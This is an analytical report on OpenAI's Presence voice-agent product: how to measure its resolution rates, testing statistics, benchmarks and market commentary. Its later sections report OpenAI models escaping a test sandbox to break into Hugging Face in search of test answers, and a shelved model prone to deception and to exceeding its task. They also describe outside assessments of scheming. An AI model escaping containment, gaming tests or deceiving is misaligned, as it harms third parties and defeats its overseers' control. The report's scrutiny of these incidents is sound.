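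Even this may be new mainly as a product. A company using the API could give Codex its own call records, ask it to suggest new instructions and write a program to compare the results. It would not have the Presence plugin, and would have to build the test calls, graders and release controls itself. That is a lot of work, but a good team could do it without any model or technique exclusive to Presence customers.

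The customer therefore gains mainly from the packaging. OpenAI has combined policies, approved actions, guardrails, simulations and monitoring into one product, which has already run on OpenAI's own support line. The customer doesn't have to figure out how these parts should work together. It can also reuse its policies and tests when it adds another agent, so Presence is better value for a company that plans three agents than for one that will only need one. OpenAI and the customer still have to work out the phone connection and identity checks for each deployment.

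The other large part is labour. Frontier customers could get OpenAI's engineers too, but the February post describes them as helping a customer's teams learn to build and run agents. With Presence, the engineers or partners help deploy a particular agent. This help is most valuable to a company that has never launched a voice agent. It is less valuable if it comes from a partner with little Presence experience, so the customer should ask how many Presence agents the partner's team has launched.

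A customer can ask OpenAI to quote separately for the software and the engineers to see what it is paying for. The engineers' work should cost much less once the agent is running, but the software charge will continue for as long as the customer uses Presence. If the software charge alone is several times the cost of the same calls on the API, the customer should work out how many developers it could hire with the difference.

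## Judging whether a Presence agent works

The only published results for Presence agents so far come from OpenAI's own phone line, and OpenAI chose which figures to publish. Fagan (2026), in *OpenAI Presence Pitches 'Trusted' AI Agents to Enterprises*, pointed out on launch day that OpenAI called the product battle-tested while every customer it named was still testing it.

### What OpenAI reported

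In July, OpenAI made three claims about its English-language phone support:

- The agent resolves 75% of inbound issues without human assistance.
- Within weeks, it met or exceeded the benchmarks OpenAI uses to grade the quality of frontline human support.
- The Codex improvement loop, with help from OpenAI's launch team, reduced handoffs to people by 15 percentage points in 10 days.

SiliconANGLE's coverage changed these claims slightly. It said Presence "processes" about 75% of support requests, which could include requests it handled badly. The article also said the agent matched the quality of help desk staff, but OpenAI compared the agent only with its benchmarks. If OpenAI's staff usually score well above those benchmarks, the agent could meet them and still do worse than the staff.

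OpenAI didn't publish the benchmarks. In 2025, OpenAI described great support as solving the issue "politely, clearly, and consistently". An AI agent never gets tired or short with people, so it may easily score well on politeness. Without a separate score for each part, a buyer can't tell whether the agent was also as accurate as a good employee.

It isn't clear what OpenAI counts as a handoff. By early September, *AI phone support*, OpenAI's help page for this line, said that the AI agent could not connect callers to a live agent or start an escalation. The page directed people reporting fraud, a compromised account or a privacy problem to chat or a web form. This is hard to reconcile with the launch post's "human handoffs". OpenAI may have changed the line after July, or it may count sending a caller to another support channel as a handoff.

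The 75% could change a good deal depending on what counts as resolved without human assistance. Suppose a caller's account has been hacked and the agent correctly tells them to open the chat window on OpenAI's website. Under a generous definition, the issue counts as resolved because nobody at OpenAI joined the call. Under a stricter one, it's a handoff, because the caller still has the problem when the call ends.

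### What OpenAI left out

A buyer would need at least six more figures to judge the line's performance:

- The number of calls. OpenAI's support operation handles millions of requests a year, but that includes chat and email. A rate of 75% over 200 calls is much weaker evidence than the same rate over 200,000.
- The mix of issues. The help page says the line is for routine questions about products, accounts and troubleshooting. An agent should do better on those than on a line where most callers dispute a charge.
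- Repeat calls. OpenAI separates conversations from the phone number the caller used. This is good for privacy, but it probably makes it harder to notice when someone rings again about the same problem.
- Customer satisfaction. Callers may dislike a service that technically answers their questions, especially if they wanted to speak to a person.
- The error rate. A confident wrong answer can end a call as quickly as a correct one.
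- A baseline. If OpenAI's previous phone service already resolved 70% of issues without staff, 75% is a small improvement. If it resolved 20%, the improvement is very large.

OpenAI presumably has most of these figures, and a company negotiating a contract can ask for them. The error rate is probably the most useful, because a high resolution rate is worth little if many of the resolutions are wrong.

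### What a fall of 15 points could mean

OpenAI didn't publish the handoff rate at the start or end of the ten days, so the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose that every issue the agent doesn't resolve goes to a person, and that the 75% describes the line at the end of the ten days. Handoffs then ended at 25%, so they must have begun at 40%. For 1,000 issues:

Before: 1,000 × 40% = 400 handoffs

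After: 1,000 × 25% = 250 handoffs

Handoffs to staff would fall from 400 to 250 per 1,000 issues, a relative drop of 37.5%. But Roche (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Presence Amid AI Agent Safety Concerns*, reported that handoffs fell "by 15%", which would be a drop of only 60, to 340. A manager who planned staffing from that figure would overestimate handoffs by 90 per 1,000 issues.

The real starting point could have been different. If the ten days came soon after the line opened, handoffs might have fallen from 60% to 45% and reached 25% later. Early gains also tend to be the easiest, since the first review of a new agent finds the most common missing instructions. In the illustration, a second cut of 15 points would leave handoffs at 10%, and a third cut of that size would be impossible. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast an agent improves after its first few weeks.

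Repeat calls could change the result too. If the agent appears to resolve 750 of 1,000 issues, but a tenth of those callers ring back because the problem is still there, the true number is:

750 − 75 = 675, or 67.5%

Even this misses callers who give up or complain elsewhere.

### What the early users have reported since

When Presence launched, OpenAI said BBVA was exploring voice support for everyday banking in Mexico, SoftBank was testing conversations in Japanese, and IAG, an Australian insurer, was exploring support during events such as severe weather. None of these three early users appears to have published a result from Presence by early December 2026.

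IAG gave the clearest timetable. In July, iTnews' *IAG turns to OpenAI Presence for faster disaster claims response* reported that work so far had been on solution design and that implementation was planned for the second half of 2026. In August, according to iTnews' *IAG sets hefty AI budget for next financial year*, IAG budgeted around $200 million for AI over the financial year and still described the OpenAI claims work as future work.

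IAG's plan also shows why a resolution rate isn't always the best measure. An IAG spokesperson said the agent would take simple claims unrelated to a disaster so that staff could reach disaster victims sooner. The most important result would be how long someone with a flooded house waits to speak to a person. The agent could resolve 90% of simple claims without shortening that wait much, for example if few people make simple claims during a storm.

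BBVA (2026) reported that two AI assistants, which are not Presence agents, had cut the average handling time for common contact-centre enquiries by more than 15% in Italy and Germany. The bank's own contact-centre teams developed the assistants, which help employees find information and prepare answers.

SoftBank Corp., which may be the SoftBank in OpenAI's launch post, has published figures for Sierra, a competitor of Presence. Eight days before the Presence launch, SoftBank (2026) announced that it would be Sierra's exclusive partner in Japan. On SoftBank's LINEMO mobile brand, Sierra's agent raised the resolution rate from 83% to 97% and customer satisfaction from 74% to 93%, compared with the existing support service.

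These figures are more useful than OpenAI's in that they include a baseline. Unresolved enquiries fell from 17 in every 100 to 3. But SoftBank now sells Sierra in Japan, so it has an interest in good results. It also didn't give the number of enquiries or explain how it defined a resolution.

Sierra's *How SoftBank’s Customer Growth Division delivers fast, high-quality customer service with AI* describes a second SoftBank case, a website agent for small businesses that handles about 100 enquiries a day. Its self-resolution rate rose from around 50% at launch to 70%. Sierra counts a conversation as resolved when its own AI judges that the conversation dealt with the customer's issue.

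An AI judge can be wrong in both directions. Suppose an agent really resolves 60 of 100 issues, and the judge accepts 95% of the real resolutions but also 30% of the failures. It would then report:

(60 × 95%) + (40 × 30%) = 57 + 12 = 69%

There is no evidence that Sierra's judge makes mistakes at these rates, but the same kind of error could distort the scores from Presence's graders.

### Deciding what counts as a correct resolution

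A company that deploys Presence can judge its agent better than OpenAI's published figures allow, because it has the session records and knows what its customers did next. OpenAI and the company define success criteria at the start of a deployment, which is the right time to write down what counts as a correct resolution. If the company waits for the first results, everyone involved will be tempted to choose a definition that makes the project look good.

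For a disputed charge, a reasonable definition of resolution would be that the agent verified the caller, applied the refund policy correctly, and did what it said it would do. The caller also shouldn't have to contact the company again about the same charge within 30 days. A correct refusal should count as a resolution even if the caller is unhappy, because otherwise the agent would score better by refunding everyone.

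The company should also count correct escalations separately. Suppose that reviewers read 1,000 billing calls and find this:

| What happened | Calls |
|---|---|
| The agent resolved the issue correctly | 680 |
| The agent got it wrong, or the caller gave up | 70 |
| The agent passed on a case that needed a person | 200 |
| The agent passed on a case it could have resolved | 50 |

A person took over in 250 of these calls, so the company could truthfully report that 75% ended without human help. But the agent correctly resolved only 68%. It did the right thing in 88% of the calls if the company counts the 200 that needed a person. All three figures describe the same agent, so a buyer who sees a single percentage needs to know which one it is.

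The 70 failures deserve the most attention. The 50 unnecessary handoffs take up some staff time, but the callers in the 70 failures have a wrong answer or no answer, and the company may not know who they are.

### Which conversations people should read

The company should choose most conversations for review at random. If reviewers read only escalated calls and complaints, they will miss wrong answers that callers believed.

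A random sample will contain few of the rarest and most expensive cases, so reviewers should read additional ones, such as refunds over $500 or calls in which the customer mentions fraud. They should report those results separately, because adding 100 difficult calls to a random sample of 400 would make the agent look worse than it usually is.

Reviewers should know the refund policy and have no stake in the project's success. It helps if two of them score some of the same calls separately. If they disagree on one call in five, the company's definition of a correct resolution is too vague, and no agent's score will mean much until the company clarifies it.

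To check a refund, the reviewer has to look in the billing system as well as the transcript. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a paper on testing agents, lists unfinished transactions among the failures that customer-service work naturally exposes, along with incorrect information, policy violations and misunderstood requests.

### Comparing the agent with the existing service

A comparison with staff is fair only if both handle the same mix of issues. An agent usually gets the simple calls, which can make it look better than the people who take the rest. In this invented example, the agent is worse than staff at both kinds of call but has the higher total:

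| | Renewal questions | Disputed charges | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 810 of 900 resolved (90%) | 40 of 100 resolved (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
| Staff | 285 of 300 resolved (95%) | 420 of 700 resolved (60%) | 705 of 1,000 (70.5%) |

The agent resolved 850 of its 1,000 calls, but staff would have resolved 915 of them. The agent might still be worth having because it costs less and answers at night, but the company should know that it is accepting a lower resolution rate.

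The best way to avoid this problem is to route calls at random. During the limited rollout, the company could send every tenth billing call to the agent and compare the results with those of the other nine over the same weeks. Comparing this month's agent with last year's staff is less reliable, since a price rise or a confusing new bill could change what people call about. If random routing isn't possible, the company should compare the results for each kind of call separately.

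The company should also count what happens after the agent transfers a call. A caller who spends six minutes with the agent and then waits ten minutes for a person has a worse experience than one who reaches a person immediately. The agent's results should include that extra time even if the employee solves the problem.

### How many calls are enough

Suppose reviewers check 400 randomly chosen calls and find 300 correct resolutions, a rate of 75%. A different 400 calls would probably give a slightly different answer. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is:

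1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.042, or about 4 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between 71% and 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many calls, so the margin would be about 8 points with 100 calls and about 2 with 1,600.

Comparing two services takes even more calls, because both results are uncertain. If the agent resolves 75% of 400 calls and staff resolve 70% of another 400, the margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 6 points, so the agent may be better, or the two may be equally good. The company would need around 1,700 calls from each to reduce that margin to 3 points.

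Serious errors are a harder problem because they are rare. Suppose the agent gets through 300 simulated calls without once refunding the wrong person. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or about 5%

An agent with a perfect score on 300 test calls could still make serious errors on about 1% of real calls. At that rate, it would make 1,000 serious errors in 100,000 calls, which is two months of traffic for a billing line that receives 50,000 calls a month.

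Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests approximates the upper limit on the error rate. To show with the same confidence that the agent makes at most one wrong refund in 1,000 calls, the company needs about 3,000 clean simulations. Software can do most of the checking by comparing each refund with the correct amount.

The calculation is valid only if the simulations are independent and resemble real calls. Three hundred simulations that reuse ten scenarios with different names and amounts provide much less evidence than 300 separate cases. Even with good tests, a hard limit in the refund tool is better protection against a very large refund than a low estimated error rate.

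### Whether the agent gives the same answer twice

Two customers with the same problem should get the same answer, but AI agents can handle identical requests differently. Researchers study this by running an agent through the same customer-service task several times.

Tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024, is a widely used set of tasks. An agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and uses tools to look up or change records. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, the retail part has 115 tasks, including returns, exchanges and address changes. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change data.

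Researchers often report the results as pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent handles a refund correctly in four of five runs. There are ten ways to choose two of the five runs, and six of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%. The overall score is the average across all tasks.

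A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) uses both measures, for one to four attempts, on τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues' 2025 successor to tau-bench. An agent with a 75% chance of success in each independent run has a pass@4 of 99.6% but a pass^4 of only 32%. A buyer who sees a score near 100% should check that it isn't pass@k, because an agent that gives a customer the wrong refund doesn't get three more attempts.

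Another agent that averages 75% could also have a pass^4 of 75%, if it always succeeds on 75 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 25. That agent is much easier to manage, because the company can send those 25 kinds of call to staff. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) notes that repeated trials show how reliable an agent is on each task, which a single run can't do.

The design of τ²-bench is also useful for a company that writes its own tests. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the benchmark's airline, retail and telecom tasks include some in which the agent must refuse a request and others in which it must make a correct change. To pass, the agent has to leave the database in the right state and meet written requirements. A billing company should likewise include many test calls in which the agent has to refuse, because if nine out of ten test callers deserve a refund,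 an agent that refunds everyone will score 90%.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, a benchmark from October 2026, gives a more encouraging result on consistency. Its 2,500 complaint scenarios cover five industries and draw on about 160,000 dialogues from the customer care accounts of companies such as Delta, Walmart and Uber. In 1,500 simulations (100 of the scenarios, each run five times with each of three models), the paper found only limited variation between runs in the length and style of the conversations and in "justice scores", which seem to rate how fairly the agent treated the customer.

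That is good evidence that the benchmark's averages are stable, but weaker evidence that each customer would get the same answer. An agent could fail a different 25 of 100 scenarios in every run, and its average would stay the same. A fairness score also doesn't measure whether the agent followed the refund policy.

All of these tests use simulated customers, and none can show how a particular Presence agent will perform with its own tools and guardrails. Guardrails might catch some of the mistakes, but real callers with bad phone lines and half-remembered account numbers might cause new ones. The tests can also have faults. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses an AI judge to score, from 1 to 10, how well the behaviour a task expects complies with the task's policy. A company should check its own staged calls in the same way, because an agent that follows the current policy will fail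 a test written for an old policy.

A Presence customer could start with its 50 riskiest billing calls and run each one five times before launch. If the agent handles a call correctly all five times, that is a good sign, though not proof. If it succeeds only three or four times, the company should put a firmer rule in the software or send such calls to a person. When calculating the error rate, the company shouldn't count the 250 runs as independent tests, because they cover only 50 situations.

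## Was OpenAI selling trust? The commentary on the launch

OpenAI made trust the theme of the Presence launch. In the launch post, it promised "trusted AI agents" and described testing and updates under the heading "Built for trust before, during, and after launch". The product page has a similar heading, "Trust built into every deployment". Several writers concluded that the controls around the agent had become the product.

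CXM made the point most directly, writing that OpenAI was selling the scaffolding around a model rather than a new model, and that it had put guardrails, testing and escalation at the centre rather than in the fine print. Fagan also described a product built on trust and guardrails, and noted that OpenAI hadn't said which model Presence used. The omission fits CXM's reading, since a company that mainly wanted to sell a model would probably have named it.

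"Trust" covers more than OpenAI described, though. Under that heading in the launch post, OpenAI wrote about simulations, graders, guardrails and approved updates, all of which concern how the agent behaves. It wrote nothing there about its own security, which was getting negative news coverage that week.

### Whether models have become interchangeable

The usual explanation for OpenAI's choice is that models alone have become a poor product. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches Presence to Help Enterprises Deploy Reliable AI Agents* (2026) described a shift from providing access to models towards providing the software and operations around them. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI推出OpenAI Presence，布局企业软件赛道* (2026), explained that the gaps between models were narrowing, prices were falling, and business customers had become more willing to switch. Customers tend to stay longer with business software.

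According to State of AI's *OpenAI Just Shipped Your Startup. As a Feature* (2026), the price of a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than a dollar by 2026. Estimates of the drop over three years range from 94.5% to 99.7%.

Those figures are prices for a fixed level of ability. A company that sets up a phone agent in 2026 wants a current model, which costs more than one that matches the best of 2023. The evidence that cheap models have nearly caught up comes from coding and reasoning, and it doesn't show whether they can follow an angry caller on a bad line. Models probably weren't interchangeable for phone work in July.

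OpenAI's strategy makes sense even so. Take the billing line with 50,000 ten-minute calls a month, which would pay $25,000 for GPT-Live-1's voice. If a rival offered the same quality at half the price, the company would save $12,500. Each extra call that the agent resolves saves about $11.66, going by the market-wide costs that 钟 reported, so the agent could save the same amount by resolving more calls:

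12,500 ÷ 11.66 ≈ 1,070 calls, or about 2% of the total

Clearer instructions or one more connected system could plausibly achieve that. For this company, setting up the model well is worth at least as much as a cheaper model, and a supplier can charge for that work.

### Old parts, and a promise OpenAI didn't make

CXM also wrote that none of the pieces of Presence were new, because every serious vendor already talks about guardrails, simulation testing and escalation to people. It didn't compare the products feature by feature, and a vendor that talks about testing may not do it well. But the general point seems right, since SoftBank had already published results from a Sierra agent serving its mobile customers, while the companies OpenAI named were still exploring or testing Presence.

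A rival that has run similar parts together for longer may therefore be the safer choice.

State of AI was most impressed by how quickly OpenAI's phone line had improved, because competitors can't match that with marketing copy. It also noted that the evidence was limited, because OpenAI had shown the Codex process working on only one deployment, in one language, with calls that OpenAI understands far better than any customer will understand its own calls. A bank whose refund rules are spread across four departments would be a harder test.

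Some competitors offered a different reason to trust them. CXM reported that Salesforce had introduced pricing for its Agentforce Help Agent under which customers pay only when the agent resolves an issue. In the weeks before the Presence launch, Zoom had been refining its tools for measuring whether agents already in use were working.

OpenAI hasn't announced that it will charge per resolution for Presence, though a customer could ask for this in its contract. The contract would then need a strict definition of a resolution, because OpenAI would earn more by counting resolutions generously.

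### A business that grows by hiring

State of AI called Presence "a services business wearing a product's clothes". OpenAI can add Presence customers only as fast as it and its partners find engineers, while ordinary software can add them as fast as they sign up. eWeek thought this approach could put off smaller companies that want quicker, self-service tools.

As a rough estimate, 100 engineers working in teams of three could finish about 66 deployments a year if each took six months. Teams should get faster as they reuse earlier work, but even 200 a year would be very few for a company that said in February it had worked with more than a million businesses.

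Rivals face a similar limit. Sacra's *CRM incumbents bundle AI into workflows* reports that Decagon and Sierra often use forward deployed engineers for integration work. The job itself therefore seems to require engineers, at least when the agent has to change records in someone else's system. OpenAI can also pass work to systems integrators, which already have staff.

Customers may be willing to trust the agent partly because of the engineers. A company launching its first voice agent probably relies on the engineers' judgement as much as on the graders. If OpenAI later opens Presence to self-service, it can sell much faster, but it will have to automate or drop some of the checks that people now perform.

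State of AI suggested checking whether customers can get Presence without OpenAI's engineers a year after launch. If they still can't, Presence will be a product for about fifty prominent companies, and competitors will still be able to win smaller ones. As of early December, less than five months after launch, it is too soon to apply that test.

### Competing with companies that build on its models

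钟 pointed out that Presence also puts OpenAI in competition for business clients with Salesforce, Zendesk and Intercom, which use its models in their customer-service products. Kustomer, a smaller firm, built its agents on OpenAI's models as well.

Sierra and Decagon are in an odd position because OpenAI made both of them Frontier partners in February. Contrary Research notes that Sierra's co-founder Bret Taylor also chairs OpenAI's board. He therefore helps oversee a company that sells a rival to Sierra's product. This looks like a conflict of interest, and OpenAI didn't address it in the launch post. More positively, State of AI reported that the connection has helped Sierra find customers.

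The market for AI customer service is attractive and could have room for several suppliers. Taylor has put the cost of a contact-centre call at $10 to $20, often more than the company earns from the person calling. 钟 cites an estimate that puts the market at $15.1 billion in 2026, growing by 25.6% a year, which would double it in about three years.

The established firms also have advantages. Asplund estimated in *Sierra vs Decagon* that Sierra's annual revenue rate had grown from $20 million to $100 million in the year to October 2025. State of AI puts Sierra's total funding at $1.585 billion. Salesforce and Zendesk often hold the customer records already, so an agent built into their software can look up an account and log a refund with less integration work than an outside agent.

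Not all of these firms depend on OpenAI. Decagon uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere as well as its own, so it could move work elsewhere if OpenAI raised prices or favored Presence. A firm that had built everything on OpenAI's API would have more reason to worry, because it would now have to trust a competitor to keep selling it good models on fair terms.

A bank that turns down Presence because it has doubts about OpenAI might buy from Decagon instead and still have an OpenAI model handling some of its calls. If the bank is concerned about who supplies the model, it has to ask each vendor which models it uses and whether one can be excluded.

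### The day before the launch

On 21 July, the day before it launched Presence, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated, but they got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

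Fagan called the timing awkward, which is hard to dispute. Fagan wrote that companies had been slow to put agents into live use because agents are difficult to secure and supervise and can surprise the people who run them. The incident illustrated these problems just as OpenAI offered Presence as the answer to them.

OpenAI can reasonably point out that the models were under test, with reduced restrictions and without the protections it uses in its products, and that their task was to find weaknesses in software. A Presence billing agent has a different job, guardrails and a short list of tools. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that the events did not affect the company's products or its customers' data.

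The post also described a test OpenAI built after the incident to measure how readily a model attacks the systems around it. OpenAI found that the attack rate could fall by more than 100 times when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This supports the reply, but the post doesn't give either rate. For example, a fall from 20% to 0.2% would still leave attacks in one run in 500. And OpenAI tested the ChatGPT setup, so the result applies to Presence only as far as the two have similar protections.

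The reply is also slightly oversimplified. An internal research model caused most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI hadn't said which models Presence used, so outsiders couldn't rule out that a Presence agent used a model involved in the incident.

The incident is therefore weak evidence of whether a Presence agent would attack anyone. It does show that a capable model trying hard to reach a goal can treat a limit as an obstacle. Roche concluded that agents can find unexpected paths through connected systems, so companies should restrict what each agent can reach. For the billing agent, that means using a login that can't open the payroll database rather than relying only on an instruction to stay out of it.

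The evidence about OpenAI's own vigilance is more worrying. One of its teams noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May. The people handling a related security problem in early July didn't grasp how serious it was, and OpenAI restarted the tests after repairs. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns about OpenAI's duties as a nonprofit, stressed that employees had made choices at every step, including how to supervise the models and how soon to resume. That criticism seems fair and is relevant to Presence, because people at OpenAI and the customer also have to notice when an agent goes wrong and stop it.

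OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors with the incident in mind, and a problem is easier to catch once you know what it looks like.

How a supplier behaves after a failure matters too. Two days after the launch, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that OpenAI "should share far more details". On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found other cases of its models exceeding the limits of a test. It published a full technical report on 26 August, five weeks after its first disclosure, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own the same day. A customer could reasonably credit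 OpenAI for this openness and still fault it for the delay in May and July.

Separately, the security firm Zenity found a flaw in workspace agents, not Presence, that could have let an attacker plant an agent inside a company. OpenAI fixed it on 8 June, four days after Zenity reported it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*. No abuse was detected, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*.

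### What a Presence customer has to trust

A company that lets Presence answer its billing line has to trust the agent's conduct, OpenAI's security and the contract, and each can fail separately. The agent might handle every refund correctly while an intruder copies call recordings from a supplier's server. Or the security might be excellent while the contract leaves the company to pay for every wrong refund.

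Presence provides evidence mainly about how the agent behaves, through simulations before launch and session records afterwards. This is better than a promise because customers can check for themselves whether the agent made a mistake, such as refunding the wrong account.

On the product page, OpenAI promises "human approval governing every change". This covers changes to how the agent works, such as a new refund rule, not each refund. If the customer doesn't require approval for refunds, the agent could issue thousands of them under rules that staff approved once.

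Sushil Kumar, the chief executive of Cyara, told Roche that human oversight should be "a checkpoint rather than the entire CX [customer experience] assurance system", with automated checks doing the rest. Cyara sells automated testing, so Kumar would be expected to say this. But nobody can review 50,000 calls a month by hand, and a small team that tries will probably start to skim.

A customer can learn almost nothing about OpenAI's security from the agent's good results. Even 3,000 clean simulations would not show who at OpenAI can open the transcripts or how fast OpenAI would report a break-in. To find that out, the customer needs security documents, outside audits and answers about past incidents. State of AI similarly wrote that a company selling governance also makes a promise about its own security, and that buyers will factor this into the price.

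The contract determines what happens when the agent or the security fails. OpenAI tells customers to treat the documents for their own deployment as the definitive source on data handling, so a general statement on the product page won't settle a dispute. A good contract could require OpenAI to reimburse mistaken refunds or report a breach within a day, but it can't make leaked recordings private again.

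A customer could borrow a useful term from OpenAI's response to the July incident. For the most severe alerts in its research systems, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The billing company could ask for the same rule, under which someone should have the authority to switch the agent off by 8:30 p.m. on a Friday if it starts refunding the wrong accounts at 8:00.

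The writers who said OpenAI had made controls the product were therefore right. But the controls only partly justify the word "trusted", because they help a customer check the agent, while the customer still has to judge OpenAI by other evidence.

### What later events add

Some of that evidence arrived in the autumn, and the first piece was favourable. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported the company's explanation that the model fell short on safety. The decision at least showed that OpenAI's tests can change its release plans.

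The reasons for scrapping Astra 6.1 are relevant to customer service. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. A billing agent that behaved this way might tell a caller that a refund had gone through when it hadn't. Because a newer model can be less obedient than an older one, a Presence customer should also ask for notice before OpenAI changes the models its agent uses.

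Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't make it. Customers face a similar problem on a smaller scale. They learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI applied its own standard and confirmed the result, and they would be unlikely to notice if a model passed when it should have failed.

Outside assessors could help with that. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its work from inside the company. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's internal tests capture problems such as deception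 and manipulation.

Critics found the access too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

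NPR also reported that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face incident, and said OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise. Korbak may have a grievance, but knows better than most outsiders what such investigators need to see.

The terms for publication are more reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but agreed that it falls short of what Altman had promised.

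The bigger limitation for a Presence customer is that the first assessments, according to OpenAI, focus on models "during training and internal use". They could help a bank judge its supplier by showing whether OpenAI catches a deceptive model before release, but they won't show whether the bank's own agent verifies callers or whether its guardrails stop a $600 refund.

The reports will also come too late for some buyers. Apollo's team has four months, so its work could run until about March 2027. A company that signs a Presence contract before then could ask for the right to delay its launch or end the contract if the assessors find a serious problem with a model its agent uses.
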